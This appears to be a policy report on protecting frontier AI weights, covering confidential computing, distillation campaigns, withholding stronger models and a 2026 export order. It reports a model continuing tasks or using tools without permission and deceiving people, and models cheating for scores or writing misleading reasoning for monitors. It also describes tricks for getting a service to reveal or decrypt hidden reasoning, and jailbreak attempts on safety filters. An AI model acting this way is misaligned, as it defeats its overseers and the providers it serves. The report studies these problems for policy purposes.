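Confidential computing is meant to prevent even a machine's owner from accessing the data on it. The hardware creates a protected area and lets the developer verify which software is running there before sending the key to the weights. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the system encrypts data moving between the server and the AI chip and blocks access by the cloud company's control software.

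According to Jain and colleagues, the weights in the AI chip's own memory are unencrypted, and access rules protect them instead. The chip reads the weights so often that decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Someone who could probe the memory physically, or get around the chip's built-in software, might still recover them. The term "encrypted memory", which people sometimes use for this arrangement, is therefore only partly accurate for these chips.

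RAND requires confidential computing at SL4 and above. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it would be a major improvement, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. Jain and colleagues say it adds a delay of about 10% to 20% and that most inference still runs without it. If tokens per second fell by the same percentage, the service in the example would need about 1,900 to 2,100 replicas instead of 1,700. Every machine that handles a request must support confidential computing, because one without it leaves a gap. Anthropic would need equally strong versions for Trainium, TPUs and two makes of GPU, because a thief could target the weakest.

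CloakLM, a system from Jain and colleagues, needs no special hardware. Ordinary serving software puts the weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory and reads them in a predictable order, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM scatters the weights across the memory and shuffles the model's layers, while the serving software keeps a map of where everything is. It also restricts traffic between the server and the chip to leave an attacker less spare capacity for copying. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, the researchers report nearly normal speed and strong resistance to the attacks they studied.

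But CloakLM gives no protection against an attacker who controls the server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers. In a rented data centre, the cloud company normally runs the hypervisor. CloakLM is therefore little help against a dishonest cloud company or a foreign state that has taken over the company's systems. The researchers describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The extra cost might put off a criminal group, but a government that classified the weights would worry mainly about states that could afford it.

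### SL5 and a public service

RAND's requirements for SL5 go much further than these defences. A public service could adopt some of them at extra expense, but others conflict with how such a service works.

| SL5 measure | Effect on a public service |
|---|---|
| Weights on a completely isolated network | Direct conflict for any copy that answers requests from the internet |
| Hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Hard to combine with several chip makers and many hosts |
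| Supervised access for everyone, with routine inspection of devices | Possible, but expensive and dependent on the hosts' cooperation |
| Constant inference time | Slower answers or wasted computing |
| Security before availability | Longer interruptions when something breaks |
| Eight independent layers of security | Possible in principle, but more equipment and slower changes |
| Formal checks of key hardware and a constant search for unknown flaws | Compatible, though costly |

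RAND deals with the conflict over isolation by making an exception for "production use", meaning the copies that answer customers. In the example, the exception would cover all 1,700 replicas. RAND acknowledges that companies need more research before they can serve a model at SL5.

Its main suggestion is to develop something like a hardware security module for AI. Banks keep cryptographic keys in these sealed devices, which can use a key but have no command for revealing it. A version for AI would accept a user's text and return an answer, with no way to request the weights. It would have to enclose at least six powerful chips with their cooling and high-speed connections, and a large service would need many hundreds of these devices. Even a perfect seal would not stop compromised software inside from hiding data in the answers, so the company would still need a way to check them.

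The restriction on suppliers would be difficult even with such a device. Thiergart argues that any added complexity gives attackers more places to try, and that SL5 requires radically simpler systems. A company that spreads its work across four families of chips and many hosts makes its systems more complex. It has good commercial reasons, since customers want more computing than any one supplier can readily provide.

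RAND proposes constant inference time because the time a computer takes can leak information about what it is doing. Taken literally, the rule would make a one-line reply take as long as a long essay. A company could perhaps apply it to each token, which would add less delay. Customers would probably notice the rule on availability more. RAND's example is a ban on connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to investigate a critical fault, which could leave a popular service offline until engineers found another way to fix it.

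Some of RAND's experts said that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces would help by letting engineers keep the service running without being able to copy the weights. But the hosts' technicians would still need to enter the buildings, and SL5 would require someone to supervise them at every site.

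A company could make all this easier by serving the public from a few purpose-built sites, but it would first have to deal with the contracts it has already signed. Anthropic told investors it expected to spend $518 billion on infrastructure with six partners. CNA reports that about 80% of that spending either can't be cancelled or must be paid even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

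## What a model's answers reveal: the distillation campaigns

A company could keep every copy of a model's weights secure and still have much of the model's capability copied through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the company sends out answers as part of its normal service.

### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns to imitate another, called the teacher. The technique is legitimate in itself. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate, AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it in research.

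Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow we expect" and only three words can come next: "rain", "snow" and "hail". The teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Before training, the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%.

Someone who can see the teacher's full probabilities can compare the two lists directly. If p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's, the training loss is

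L(full) = −Σ p ln q,

where Σ means adding up over the three words. Here the loss is about 0.99. It reaches its minimum, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student calculates its probabilities from a score for each word, and training pushes each score in proportion to p − q. In this case it raises "rain" by 0.3 units and lowers "snow" by 0.2 and "hail" by 0.1.

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the text. If the teacher picks "rain", the customer can't tell whether its probability was 70% or 99%. The loss then depends only on the student's probability for the word that appeared:

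L(text) = −ln q(chosen word).

Training now treats the chosen word as the only right answer, so any single push is too strong or points the wrong way.

| What the student trains on | Push on "rain" | Push on "snow" | Push on "hail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The text "rain" (70% of the time) | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| The text "snow" (20% of the time) | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
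| The text "hail" (10% of the time) | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Average over many texts | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The average push from text is the same as the push from the full probabilities. Text-only access makes distillation noisier, so the student needs more examples, but it can still move towards the same result. A customer who requested this continuation 100 times could typically estimate the 70% to within about five percentage points. In practice, nobody needs to repeat a request this way, because similar choices recur across millions of different answers.

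Text also has some advantages. Two models often divide words into different tokens, which makes their probabilities awkward to compare, but any model can train on plain text. The customer can also discard bad answers, for instance by running the code in them and keeping only what works. For hard problems, the most valuable text is often the reasoning that comes before the answer, because a student can imitate the steps instead of discovering them.

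The amount of text can be quite small if the student model is already capable. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to refine Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an existing model whose basic training Alibaba had already paid for.

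### The campaigns that US companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says that Chinese companies reached the model through resellers with large networks of fake accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the same three.

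| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities or material sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot, February disclosure | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax, February disclosure | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and the use of software tools |
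| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, and separately hacking skills |
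| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Improved versions of its own users' conversations |

In September, Anthropic gave no exchange counts for SenseTime, which it says bought other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax, which it says set up a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers, of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added together.

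The counts are a poor measure of how much useful training data each company got. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. In February Anthropic said DeepSeek was also using Claude as a grader, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training DeepSeek's own model. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers to the customers, who believed they were using a Chinese model. The requests DeepSeek passed on also leaked secrets to Anthropic, including working login details for a Russian government database.

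Even the largest campaign, Alibaba's, could be hard to see in total traffic. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that would be about 3 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the output of a service that produces a trillion tokens a day. Anthropic instead looked for many accounts that behaved alike. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

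Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

OpenAI told a House committee in a February memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. On 30 September OpenAI disclosed another campaign. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot.

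### How the campaigns obtained hidden reasoning

Several US companies no longer show customers their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba's simplest way around this was to add a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer.

Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more elaborate method. A provider may send the customer's software an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request. This lets the model continue its work without the provider storing the record. Anthropic says the two companies saved these records, put them into new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. OpenAI saw the same method in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators got the service, which already had the key, to reveal the contents, rather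 than breaking the encryption themselves.

Independent researchers had tested a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. Tom's Hardware also notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many of July's 16,000 requests succeeded, so the figure doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

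### Denials and the US response

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the disclosure. Moonshot later denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to architectural changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

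Outsiders can't easily judge the accusations because the accusing companies hold the logs. Those companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter export controls. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. Anthropic gave more detail, including the match with Moonshot's staff, but no outsider has published a check of the underlying records.

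The US government supports the companies' account. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. StepFun does not appear in either of Anthropic's 2026 disclosures, which suggests the agencies had other sources. MeriTalk lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

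The US government has responded mostly with warnings and coordination. In April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of distillation in a memo, and the administration offered to share information with AI companies. The State Department told diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. In July, US officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month.

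In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the April plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. One difficulty is that distillation isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. The US companies' complaint is also somewhat awkward because they have been accused of training on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes. But using fake identities and stolen payment cards is fraud, which gives governments a firmer basis for action than distillation itself.

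### What the answers do not reveal

A distilled student doesn't contain the teacher's weights. It may have a different architecture and number of parameters, and it only approximates the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of request its developers collected. Even a record of every possible answer wouldn't identify the weights, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, reorders the numbers in the file but doesn't change the answers. The answers also don't directly reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the methods that produced the model.

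There is a partial exception. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of some commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. The layer was the last one, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. If h is the internal state, a list of d numbers, and W is the last layer, the scores are

z = Wh.

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. With three tokens and d = 2, for instance, every set of scores lies on one plane through the origin. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can find the plane, which reveals d and most of the information in W. They can't determine W exactly, because a different W combined with a different h can give the same scores.

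The attack needed more than the text of a model's answers. Providers also let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token, and Carlini and colleagues combined these features to work out the full set of scores. For two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, the attack cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about it. The attack did not recover the many layers before the last one, which hold most of the model's weights, and nobody has publicly shown how to extract a whole frontier model from its answers.

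A government that classified the weights could therefore reasonably say that a service open to the public keeps them secret. That secrecy might not help much, because a hostile state that wants help with hacking needs a model with that ability, not those particular weights. Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that a distilled model could become more useful for dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected text contained little on either subject. The company published no measurements with this claim, but it is plausible if better general reasoning helps with both. The distilled model also doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards.

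### How much distillation explains the small lead of closed models

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these figures are a rough guide to how far Chinese developers are behind.

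Distillation could produce a lag of this length. The student's developer has to wait for the teacher to go on sale, then collect answers, train and test. If collection took one month and the rest took three, the student would appear four months after the teacher. But a laboratory that did all its own research with slightly less success could also be four months behind, so the lag doesn't show which explanation is right. The lag is also measured from products on sale, so a company that keeps a better model for its own use has a longer lead than the figures show.

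A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. DeepSeek, for example, has published its own efficiency techniques. American companies and universities also publish useful methods, and researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, which controls on a model's answers cannot prevent. American companies can also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

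The best available test of how much distillation matters is what happens when it becomes harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This would be good evidence that distillation matters, but it rests on one person's account of one model. New US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres also took effect that month and threatened to delay the model further. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and credited its performance to a new design.

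Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two restrictions affect different stages of training. Distillation helps mainly with post-training, which refines a model's performance on particular tasks. Pretraining builds the basic abilities and needs large numbers of chips. People familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. This suggests that answers from Claude can't replace the chips needed for a new flagship model.

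Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains from distillation were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The evidence supports that claim better than it supports calling distillation the main reason competitors catch up. Closed models would probably have a somewhat longer lead without distillation, though how much longer is unknown. A government that stopped distillation completely should still expect competitors to catch up by other means.

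### Defences and their cost to paying customers

Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, which leaves less for a student model to imitate. It also stops new API accounts from keeping encrypted reasoning after changing the instructions or messages that came before it. OpenAI has added checks that can hold back part of an answer if it might expose hidden reasoning. Each measure has a downside for honest customers. A programmer debugging software may need a reasoning step that the summary omits. Developers also have less freedom to shorten long conversations by editing old messages.

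Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but even a very accurate system can flag many honest users. Suppose a service has 500 million honest users and 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and its system catches every fraudulent account but also flags 0.1% of honest users. It would flag 500,000 honest users, about 95% of everyone it flagged. Requiring identification only from accounts with several suspicious signs reduces this number but gives a careful distiller a better chance of avoiding the check. Neither approach stops a company from buying conversations that honest customers had through a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

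A provider can also alter its answers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to do this without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The weather example shows why that is difficult. If the provider changed the probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 20%, a student would learn the wrong ones. But a paying customer would also get a word other than the teacher's most likely one 50% of the time instead of 30%. The provider could alter answers only for suspicious accounts, but then any honest customer it had misjudged would get a worse product without knowing why.

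A company can protect some abilities more directly by having its model refuse certain requests. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, where it expected weaker safeguards. Refusals are therefore less effective if a competitor sells a similar ability without them. They also inconvenience security professionals who need that ability for defence.

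By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. These models have far fewer users, and the company knows them better, so a distiller would have trouble opening thousands of accounts unnoticed. The drawback of this protection is that almost nobody can buy the models.

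## Holding back the strongest model and selling a lesser one

A company that keeps its best model from most customers can still sell them something close to it. Anthropic and OpenAI tried three ways of doing this in 2026. Anthropic put different safeguards around one set of weights, OpenAI sold a cheaper model while withholding a stronger one, and Anthropic also delayed a public release while selected companies used a model for defence. The companies owned the weights in every case, so officials probably had no power to classify them under the current order. If the government first acquired control of the weights, classification would work much better for some of these designs than for others.

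### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. A government order soon interrupted access to both, though Anthropic later restored access.

The difference is in the software around the weights. Separate AI systems monitor Fable's traffic for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic calls these systems classifiers, but this report calls them filters to avoid confusion with official secrecy. When a filter detects one of these subjects in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Programmers who use the API get a refusal unless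 they set up rerouting.

Anthropic reported that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. A customer whose request goes to Opus gets a noticeably weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores of 80.3% for Fable and 69.2% for Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, and 29.3% for Fable and 13.4% for Opus on a harder coding test. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad so that it could launch sooner. At first, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus, so biologists with legitimate questions were paying for Fable but usually getting answers from Opus.

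The filters are hard to get past. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such method and hopes to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can catch the people using them.

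The filters are separate programs from the model, so they don't help once someone has stolen the weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights from a commercial server would have Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example through theft, although it did not think such states were prioritizing this.

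Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights, a government could not classify one model's weights without classifying the other's. Every server running Fable would then hold secret material, and the engineers and host companies with access to it would need clearances. Anthropic would have to withdraw Fable or rebuild the service at cleared sites. The government could more easily classify what an agency learned by using Mythos 5, such as a list of flaws in a foreign power's software, because the agency would have produced that information itself.

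### A cheaper model on sale and a stronger one inside

A company avoids the problem of shared weights by selling the public a different model. In late September 2026 OpenAI called off the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. The model could continue a task or use outside tools without permission, and OpenAI also found problems with deception.

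OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Astra here means GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model already on sale, not the one OpenAI had just withheld.

| Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $50 |
| Cost per task on a test of scientific work | $5.47 | $23.80 |
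| Failure rate in a safety test of computer use | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Rate of attempts to get around warnings | 23.5% | 17.4% |

These figures show that a company can offer most customers a good product while withholding its strongest model, especially if customers care about price, but they don't measure how much ability OpenAI held back.

OpenAI may have made Sol by distilling one of the two Astra models, since AI companies often make their cheaper models that way, but no known public document confirms this. OpenAI's description of Sol as "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol" doesn't specify where the improvement came from.

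If the government had classified GPT-6.1 Astra, officials could argue that Sol was derived from a secret model and needed the same marking. That argument would be stronger if Astra's capabilities were classified, not just its weights. A cautious official might insist that the company train its public model without using the secret one, which would probably make the product worse or more expensive.

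GPT-6.1 Astra is otherwise the best candidate for classification among the three cases. No customer depended on its weights, so OpenAI could in principle have moved them to an isolated network without closing a service. The main obstacle would be employees' use of the model. OpenAI says it introduced GPT-6 Astra internally "weeks before launch", and a company that uses unreleased models this way would have to stop most employees from using a classified one or get them cleared.

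Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily protect it from spies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed alignment only with RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2).

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which secrecy would also have done little to address. Running it on an isolated network would limit what it could reach, but it would still sometimes deceive the people working with it.

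OpenAI had a newer Astra on sale within about seven weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and the next day described its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. The newer Astra is probably at least as capable as the older one, though nobody has shown this publicly. If it is, a ten-year classification of the older model would have stopped being useful almost at once.

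### Delay under Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as a safeguard. It announced that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities for which no fix existed. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports that the company instead shared a version with selected companies to strengthen their defences, an arrangement Anthropic called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Blaze.

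The partners could find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to offer the same level of ability to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards, and it did so with Fable 5 about two months later. By then the company had moved from simply delaying release to the first design, in which everyone gets the model but only approved users get its full hacking capabilities.

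During those two months the government could have classified the weights of Mythos Preview without taking away a public product. The weights sold afterwards were different, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were a new model. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so by June the classification would have protected an ability that the public was already using in a filtered form. An official could have set an early date for lifting the classification, but only by guessing when the safeguards would be ready.

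Secrecy could also have interfered with the repairs, because officials might have classified some of the flaws found under a government programme. Fixing open-source software normally means publishing the corrected code, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the correction. The Linux Foundation's volunteers, many of them outside the United States, could hardly do that work if the flaws were classified.

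### How far internal models are ahead

All three designs depend on the company having a model worth holding back. In August 2025 AI Frontiers wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. Its main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI did not plan to release that model for months, though it launched GPT-5 that same August. Part of such a gap is the time needed for testing, and for GPT-6 Astra the gap was apparently only weeks.

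Evidence from late 2026 points to a larger gap, at least in mathematics. In September OpenAI told reporters that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough (Fortune, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. If the two are the same model, it had been ahead of the company's products for at least eleven weeks by 24 November. At Anthropic, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. He had worked on it with a research version of Claude that the company had not released. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof.

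A proof is unusually good evidence because outsiders can check it without access to the model. It is less clear how much of the achievement came from better weights. A company can let a model work on one famous problem for far longer than a customer would pay for, and in this case a mathematician also chose the problem and worked on the proof. Someone using the same weights through an ordinary subscription might see a smaller improvement.

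*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. One worry was that models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for a higher score. Another was that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

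The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, but they were anonymous, and Mills gives no measurements of the gap. The companies haven't adopted either proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier and said its new safety requirements could slow future releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

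According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option under consideration is to let outsiders benefit through products for businesses, science and mathematics instead of releasing the models' full capabilities. In the strictest version, a company could keep the model on an isolated network and sell finished work, such as a proof or a candidate drug, after its staff had inspected it. This would suit a classified model much better than a chatbot does, because few of the model's answers would leave the company, but it would serve far fewer people.

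Companies also have a commercial reason to hold models back. AI Frontiers argues that a model able to speed up AI research may be worth more to its developer than to customers, since selling it would give competitors the same help. The gap between the models companies keep and the ones they sell could therefore widen without a government order.

### How long a delay remains useful

Delaying a model's release helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Suppose defenders know of N serious flaws and can repair r of them a month, so they need D = N / r months to finish. If a rival releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards after R months, N − rR flaws will still be open, or none if R is longer than D. Holding the model back beyond either R or D months loses sales without making anyone much safer.

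If defenders had 3,000 flaws to fix and repaired 400 a month, to use illustrative numbers, they would need seven and a half months. They would still have 600 flaws left if rivals caught up after six months, but if rivals took 18 months, they would finish well before then. In April, Anthropic's Graham gave a range of six to 18 months for other companies to release models like Mythos Preview, Axios reported. He didn't say how likely different times within that range were, so his estimate doesn't settle whether this delay would give defenders enough time.

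The shorter end seems more realistic. OpenAI and others were already working on similar models in April, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Secrecy before a release could give defenders a little longer, but a rival doing its own research won't wait for it.

Repairs are also slower than the formula implies. A software company can write a fix in a day and then wait months for hospitals or small firms to install it. The model may also keep finding new flaws, so that the defenders never finish. Using the illustrative figures, they would have closed only 800 flaws in the two months before Anthropic launched Fable 5, leaving 2,200 open. Releasing the model without filters at that point would have been reckless, and the company's decision to keep the hacking skills behind them looks sensible.

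AI Frontiers calls the time between internal and public availability an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is valuable only if defenders can use the model during it, as the Glasswing partners did. If a government let only its own staff use the model, most of the software the public relies on would be no better protected when a rival's version arrived.

### Testing a model that the public can't use

Models kept from the public also receive much less scrutiny than those sold as products. Anyone with an account can test Fable 5, and outside companies ranked it soon after its launch. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5, so it relied on Anthropic's statement that the two models were equally capable. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) observed in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and that the federal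 government required no transparency.

The natural reply is that only testers need access. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK AI Security Institute both examined Mythos 5, and Anthropic published some of their findings. AI Frontiers proposes extending the voluntary tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to earlier stages of development. A few specialists using a version without safeguards may learn more about the model's dangers than thousands of customers using a filtered one.

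Private testing works well for dangers that specialists already know to look for, but less well for failures that appear only in unusual use. It also depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5 itself and gave the UK institute only a brief initial period to try to break the safeguards on Fable. Classification would also require American testers to have clearances and the British institute to get permission from Washington, and neither group could freely publish its findings.

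Testing shortly before release can also come too late. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, so a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still evaluating it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told her. Evaluators who work inside a company could start testing during training. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI had agreed to "at least some form" of this.

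## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two AI models that it neither owned nor had classified. Export controls are milder than classification in most respects, but Anthropic still took both models offline within hours, and the public version stayed offline for almost three weeks.

### Two White House documents and a launch

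On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing for new models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the signed order made the review voluntary.

The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework for the review. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials.

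The order classifies the tests that officials use, but not the models. It also states that its review provisions do not authorize requiring a licence to release a model.

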